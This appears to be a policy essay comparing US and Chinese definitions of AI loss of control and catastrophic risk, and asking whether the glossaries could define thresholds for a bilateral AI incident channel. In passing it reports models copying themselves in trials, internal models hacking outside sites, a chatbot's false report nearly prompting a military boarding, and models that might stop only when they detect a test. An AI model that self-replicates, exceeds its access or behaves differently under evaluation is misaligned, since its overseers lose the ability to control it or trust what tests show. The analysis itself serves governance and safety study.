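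Whether the weapon case counts as loss of control depends on who the "humans" in the American definition are. In the March 2026 CISS collection, Xiao Qian describes a RAND study in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recreating a dangerous virus. A model that gave an extremist such guidance would be following a human's directions, so humans would not have lost control of it. But its developer might be unable to direct or oversee it, especially if it were an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If "humans" meant developers, every open-weight model would be out of control once strangers ran it on their own computers, even for harmless tasks.

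The Chinese definition has the same ambiguity. A model that helps an extremist fails to serve the objectives its developer intended, but it does serve the extremist's objectives. Li avoided the question in this case by giving weapons knowledge a separate heading, but it would arise again if, for example, a criminal used a model to write fraudulent emails.

One advantage of a wide definition is that it includes minor failures, which can be early signs of serious ones. Engineers in other dangerous industries study minor failures for that reason. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed how researchers and safety-critical industries define loss of control, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Air Canada chatbot's error would presumably be a deviation at most. With grades like these, the Chinese experts could keep the wide definition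 and still distinguish a wrong answer about air fares from an AI that competes with humanity for control. Li's report ends with a diagram that sets the level of control against risk, which suggests that Li also thinks of control as a matter of degree.

The wide definition could also be used to justify political censorship. Li's list of measures against loss of control includes filters that check what users ask a model and block undesired answers. Such filters can stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but Chinese companies also need them to block political content. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Li does not mention politics, but a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would be failing to operate as its makers intended, so an official could describe censoring it as preventing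 a loss of control.

### Does risk vocabulary serve national advantage?

Dong Ting of CISS thinks governments and companies now compete over how AI risk is defined. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why experts keep agreeing on shared dangers at conferences while their countries go on competing. She answers that nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, so governments and companies can promote the risks that suit them.

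According to Dong, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends Europe's experience in regulating data. China describes AI safety as a "global public good", which Dong sees as a challenge to Western dominance. She finds the same pattern among companies, citing OpenAI's emphasis on alignment. In her view, the power lies in getting others to accept one's own definition as scientific consensus.

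Dong writes that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define risk. She also includes her own country among those that promote a convenient story, which makes her argument harder to dismiss as propaganda.

Still, the published definitions fit her account poorly. The American experts' entry on existential risk does not mention AI and could cover a worldwide power cut, although they could have centred it on frontier models. The scenario of a self-aware AI that seeks power, which might seem typical of Silicon Valley, appears in the Chinese report and comes from a framework backed by the Chinese government. Sheehan and Singer judge that this framework was mainly for a domestic audience, since Chinese regulators use it to develop standards and released it at a domestic cybersecurity event. A warning written largely for China's own officials is hard to explain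 as a bid for advantage abroad, although the framework also has an official English translation.

Dong's description of the United States fits American AI companies and researchers better than it fits the government. In the June 2026 collection, Xiao writes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions there. Chinese experts have adopted some of the vocabulary that Dong calls American. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, warns that the two countries must not jointly contribute to "systemic, or even existential, risk". The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This borrowing suggests that the two sides do not use only the terms that serve them.

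A definition can serve someone's interests and still be right. In 1972 the United States wanted a definition of a heavy missile that would restrict the Soviet Union more than itself, but the SS-19 was in fact much larger than the missile it replaced. Dong's contrast with nuclear weapons is too simple, because governments have argued for decades about deterrence and strategic stability even though the weapons' effects are measurable.

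Dong has a stronger case about the choice of labels. In the March 2026 collection, Xiao regrets a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security", because cooperation is harder when governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national security. Chinese normally uses *ānquán* for both words, so Xiao translates the new label as *ānquánhuà* (安全化), roughly "securitisation", which sounds like a criticism. Xiao's example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The old and new names are identical in the Chinese sentence, and only the English in brackets shows the change.

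Dong recommends accepting that countries will see AI risk differently and letting several models of governance compete and learn from each other. She considers a single framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary". Parallel glossaries suit this approach because neither side has to give up its own definition. Her colleagues seem to want somewhat more agreement. In February 2026, three weeks after the definitions of loss of control appeared, more than 40 Chinese and American participants met in Munich and again worked on clarifying the term. They hoped to "reach further consensus", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

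## Whether the glossaries could supply definitions for AI thresholds

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they did not define an incident. No entry in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries would work as a definition as it stands, but drafting the glossaries has already raised several of the problems that a working definition would have to solve.

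### Official talks, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

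When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, the White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account has nearly the same sentence (维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定), but it can also be read as saying that the presidents uphold an existing decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The difference matters little, since humans control nuclear use under either reading. Sun Chenghao of CISS later described the principle more broadly, as ensuring that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which taken literally would include missiles in flight, though nobody can recall them.

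None of these versions covers what happens before the decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reports 20 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but based on a false report. Qi Haotian argues similarly, in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, that AI is embedded at many points in the systems around the nuclear button. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the 2024 announcement. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

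Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to pursue "strategic stability". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define the term differently. The first session on AI took place in New York in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments published different descriptions of what they had agreed.

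| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Change of name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

On 29 September an executive order told American agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The White House claimed that Trump and Xi had both accepted the new name, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Xinhua's Chinese text uses the ordinary word for AI, *réngōng zhìnéng* (人工智能), and its English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish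 AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI".

Interpreters could mislead Chinese officials by translating "superintelligence" literally. The literal translation, *chāojí zhìnéng* (超级智能), normally means a machine far more capable than any human, so an official who heard of a channel for *chāojí zhìnéng* incidents could reasonably think it did not cover chatbots. A list of equivalent terms could fix this with one entry pairing the new American term with *réngōng zhìnéng* (人工智能), "artificial intelligence".

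The gap is harder to repair in English because American officials no longer have a separate official word for superintelligence in the older sense. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They may have meant AI in general or machines that surpass people.

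Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement did, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". An officer who takes one minute to approve 200 targets from an AI system is involved in the decision but may not control it.

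In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained.

### Which incidents would count?

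Bessent said in early November that the channel was for "serious incidents", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts do not include the word "serious". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

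Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that relies on a CNN investigation, describes a near miss in the spring of 2026 that shows why the definition matters. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

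A chatbot's wrong answer nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. This was a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the chatbot did not do what people intended, but not under the American one, because the analysts could stop using it at any time. The incident seems like something the two governments should discuss, but if every wrong answer counted, there would be too many alerts to read. Even a much narrower category would be large. Huxiu cites a count by the British think tank CLTR of 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day.

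Each government could send alerts based on its own definition. This would suit parallel glossaries and the 2024 model of separate declarations, but silence would be hard to interpret. If an American AI agent made unwanted copies of itself and engineers deleted them all, Washington might see no loss of control and send no alert. Chinese officials who later found out would think the Americans had hidden a loss of control. Huxiu reports that it is still unsettled who decides what is serious, and that China does not want one side to set the definition alone.

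### When is an AI project "destabilizing"?

Some proposals would attach much heavier consequences to a definition. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fear of sabotage by rivals would discourage every state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on a project's training and could eventually bomb its data centres.

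Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of sabotaging a "destabilizing AI project", but deterrence can work only if a government can tell which projects its rival would consider destabilizing. An American company might double the size of a data centre because it has more customers. Chinese analysts could see the new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, but not whether the company was using the chips inside to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. If they guessed wrong and China attacked, Americans would see an unprovoked act of war.

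A defender of the proposal could answer that some vagueness helps, since a rival that does not know exactly where the line is will stay further from it. Sidney Graybeal liked the ABM Treaty's vague language for a similar reason. But the usual response to a suspected breach of that treaty was a complaint in a private commission, and vagueness is much more dangerous when the response is a cyberattack or an air strike.

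The glossaries offer little help in defining AI thresholds. The American entry on strategic stability concerns incentives to use force, so a project would be destabilising if it gave one side a rational reason to attack. But under the deterrence proposal, a rival has a reason to attack a project because it considers the project destabilising, which would make the definition circular.

### Three entries as limits

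The arms treaties showed that a definition used to set a limit needs a property the other side can observe, a number or closed list, a counting rule, a way to check compliance, and a forum for disputes. The Brookings–Tsinghua entries meet few of these requirements.

Neither glossary gives a numerical threshold for "loss of control." They don't specify how long people must be unable to intervene, how many must have tried, or whether a laboratory test counts. A company may know whether the system it runs still follows instructions, but a foreign government normally cannot observe this.

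The American entry for "catastrophic risk" gives numbers for how bad the event would be, such as 20% of a nation's population, but not for how likely it must be. Almost any powerful technology carries some tiny risk of such an event. The American standard for one-point safety in nuclear weapons set both an amount of energy and a probability of one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way, so a number for it would be largely a guess.

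Neither the American nor the Chinese entry for "controllability" would work as a threshold. A rule against uncontrollable AI would ban every large model under the American entry, which requires understanding, and almost nothing under the Chinese one, which emphasises the power to intervene.

The Chinese version is at least testable. Engineers could order a system to stop many times and count the failures. If it stopped 3,000 times in a row, and the tests were independent and typical of real use, they could be about 95% confident that it would fail less than once in 1,000 orders. A system that failed once in 1,000 orders would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The assumption that the tests are typical of real use is the weak point, because a model that could detect a test might stop only when tested.

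### Thresholds in law and in safety frameworks

California and the European Union base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by its developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose that risk.

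Engineers can estimate the figure with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It is over the European line and under the Californian one.

This figure is harder for outsiders to check than the number of silos. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Satellite images could show that a data centre was large enough to do this, but an inspector would need its internal records to know whether it had.

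Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one two years later would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ and fall below the Californian threshold. The Commission can change the European figure without a new law, and a treaty between rivals would need a similar way to update its threshold.

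California also defines "catastrophic risk", but very differently from the American experts. Its definition concerns a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in which a model gives expert help with certain weapons, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The glossary's threshold for the United States is about 68 million people, more than a million times higher, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask which American definition applied.

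These laws also cover loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research observe. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but does not define the phrase. The EU's code of practice describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is closer to a testable definition than either glossary entry because it names three things people must be able to do.

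Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase their own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves, or consistently mislead their designers about any of these abilities.

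Within a year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models had crossed the first line. One copied itself in half of the trials and the other in 90%. But the researchers had given the models the necessary tools and told them to make the copies, so humans had arguably approved the copying. Nobody had written a rule for deciding whether such cases crossed the line. Developers did not stop work on either model.

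The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk they consider intolerable. In an accompanying study, the laboratory found that several models had passed yellow lines, for example in persuading people, but none had passed a red one. Developers can use the framework to decide when to add safeguards, but it is voluntary and they judge their own results.

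| | Property | Number or list | Counting rule | Checking | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, both glossaries | Whether people can oversee or intervene | None | None | None | None |
| Catastrophic risk, US glossary | Harm to people, loss of infrastructure | 20% and 50% | None | None | None |
| Controllability, both glossaries | Understanding, or power to intervene | None | None | None | None |
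| California law | Training compute, revenue | 10²⁶ and $500 million | Later training counts | Published plans, incident reports | State courts |
| EU law | Training compute | 10²⁵ | Computation is cumulative | Documents and tests on demand | Commission and EU courts |
| Scientists' red lines | Abilities and actions of a system | Five lines | None | None | None |
| Shanghai framework | Test results | Yellow and red lines | Each model assessed separately | Developer's own tests | None |

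GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on AI's catastrophic risks, and cites frameworks and laws from several countries. These documents increasingly list the same dangers, but the figures and procedures that would turn those dangers into limits still differ, and only domestic authorities enforce them.

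### A technical vocabulary both countries already share

Engineers have made more progress on common definitions than the security experts, with much less publicity. The 2022 international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for a given set of human-defined objectives. China's national standard GB/T 41867, from the same year, has a nearly identical definition in Chinese. The two definitions of AI in the 2024 glossaries differed much more.

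Negotiators could therefore take their definition of an AI system from the standards. They would need to be careful with the definition's last phrase, because people worry most about systems that pursue objectives no human gave them, and a lawyer could argue that such a system was no longer an AI system. The better reading is that it still is one, because people built it to serve human objectives, whatever it did later, and a treaty could say so in one sentence.

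The ISO definition of controllability needs a bigger change. It requires that "a human or another external agent" be able to intervene in the system, and that agent could be another AI. Companies increasingly have AI systems monitor each other, and two such systems might both count as controllable under the standard even if no person could stop either.

The standards are voluntary and deliberately general, so they contain no thresholds. Their advantage over the two security glossaries is that engineers in both countries already use them.

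### One entry as a usable threshold

The following illustrative draft uses the two entries for "loss of control" to define a trigger for the warning channel. Neither government has proposed it.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A reportable loss of control occurs when a covered AI system, without instructions from its operator, (a) runs commands on a computer that the operator has not authorised it to use, or (b) keeps running for more than 60 minutes after the operator orders it to stop. | 所涉人工智能系统未经其运营者指示，有下列情形之一的，构成应通报的失控：（一）在运营者未授权其使用的计算机上执行命令；（二）在运营者发出停止指令后继续运行超过60分钟。 |
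| 2. Covered systems | A covered AI system contains a model whose training, including later training, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. | 所涉人工智能系统，是指所含模型的训练（包括后续训练）计算量超过10²⁶次运算的人工智能系统。 |
| 3. Counting | Acts by copies of one model that begin within the same 24 hours count as one loss of control. Tests on computers with no outside connection do not count. | 同一模型的各副本在同一个24小时内开始实施的行为，计为一次失控。在不与外部连接的计算机上进行的测试不计入。 |
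| 4. Duty and checking | The party where the operator is based notifies the other within 24 hours of discovery and keeps the system's logs for one year for joint review. | 运营者所在方应在发现后24小时内通报另一方，并将系统日志保存一年，供双方共同审查。 |
| 5. Disputes | If either party raises a doubtful case, a joint commission meets within seven days. | 任何一方提出存疑情形的，联合委员会应在七日内开会。 |

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Clause 1(a) of the draft would make such an incident reportable if the model was above the compute line. The draft would not cover an extremist's use of an obedient model to design a weapon, or the chatbot's error about the cargo ship, although that error came closer to causing a clash between the two countries. The Chinese experts included weapons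 knowledge in their definition, and Bessent reportedly wanted to discuss keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, so both governments might ask for a separate clause on misuse.

American and Chinese negotiators would probably disagree over the compute figure. American companies have more advanced chips and have probably trained more models above 10²⁶ operations, so the United States would send most of the alerts. American negotiators might ask for a lower figure, or for a test of what a model can do. Chinese negotiators could reply that the largest models are the most dangerous.

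The word "operator" would be just as contentious. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can run. If someone in Brazil ran one and it broke into a bank, the operator would be in neither China nor the United States, so nobody would have to send an alert. The United States would want to hold the developer responsible, but China would see this as an attack on its strategy of releasing open models.

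"Operator" is also a translation problem. In English it can mean the company that runs a service or the person at the keyboard. The Chinese draft uses *yùnyíngzhě* (运营者), which suggests the company; the person at the keyboard would be *cāozuòzhě* (操作者). If an employee let an AI agent into a customer's server against company rules, the operator would have authorised the access under one reading of the English but not under the Chinese. A glossary compiler would be more likely than a tired negotiator to notice this.

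The phrase "without instructions from its operator" excludes deliberate cyberattacks from the definition, but a government could still attack a rival's network with an AI system and then falsely report a loss of control. Without the phrase, governments would have to report their own secret operations through the channel, which they would not do. Military systems raise the same difficulty, and both armed forces would probably demand an exemption.

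Clause 4 is the weakest part. The company or government that had lost control would hold the logs, and the other side could not check by satellite or similar means that they were complete. The other side might see signs of an incident if the system reached computers abroad, but an incident that stayed within one country could go unreported without anyone else finding out.

Only the first clause draws much on the glossaries. They supplied the idea that people must be able to oversee a system and intervene, and the disagreement over whether losing one of these abilities is enough. The compute figure comes from California, the method of counting and the commission come from arms control, and the 60-minute figure has no particular source.

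### Would the glossaries help the drafters?

The glossaries would help mainly because their writers know where the disagreements are. A negotiator who had read the entries on loss of control would ask at once whether a bad answer or misuse counts, and whether people must lose both oversight and the power to intervene. Without the glossaries, officials might not discover that they disagreed until after the first incident.

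The dialogue has also trained people in working out definitions. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds, and its participants include former officials and scholars who brief their governments. Sun writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic, and that finding "mutually acceptable red lines" is therefore crucial. After several years of arguing over definitions, the participants are well placed to begin that work. They also have texts in both languages to start from, though the illustration suggests these would need a lot of rewriting.

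The disclaimers prevent anyone from citing an entry as a commitment, but governments could still adopt the same words in a new agreement. A more serious problem is that the entries go out of date quickly. The 2024 glossaries had no entry for large language models, and within two years American agencies had to use a new name for the whole field. These changes come too fast for a glossary published every year or two, but a commission with the power to update definitions could handle them.

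The hardest problem is that each government has a reason to define its rival's strengths as the danger. Before the September talks, Chinese state television called for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank recommends that the two countries agree on a narrow definition of a genuine threat and widen it later. But a threshold based on the largest training runs would restrict mainly American companies, and one based on the release of open weights would restrict mainly Chinese ones. Each side could present its preferred threshold as a neutral safety measure, and might believe it was one.

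Negotiators could pair limits so that each country accepts one it dislikes in return for one it wants. Such bargains were common in arms control, but they depend on governments wanting an agreement, and Trump opposes global rules on AI. Sending an alert causes a country some embarrassment, while a limit on development could shrink the leading country's lead. The two governments are therefore more likely to agree on what counts as an incident than on what counts as a dangerous project.
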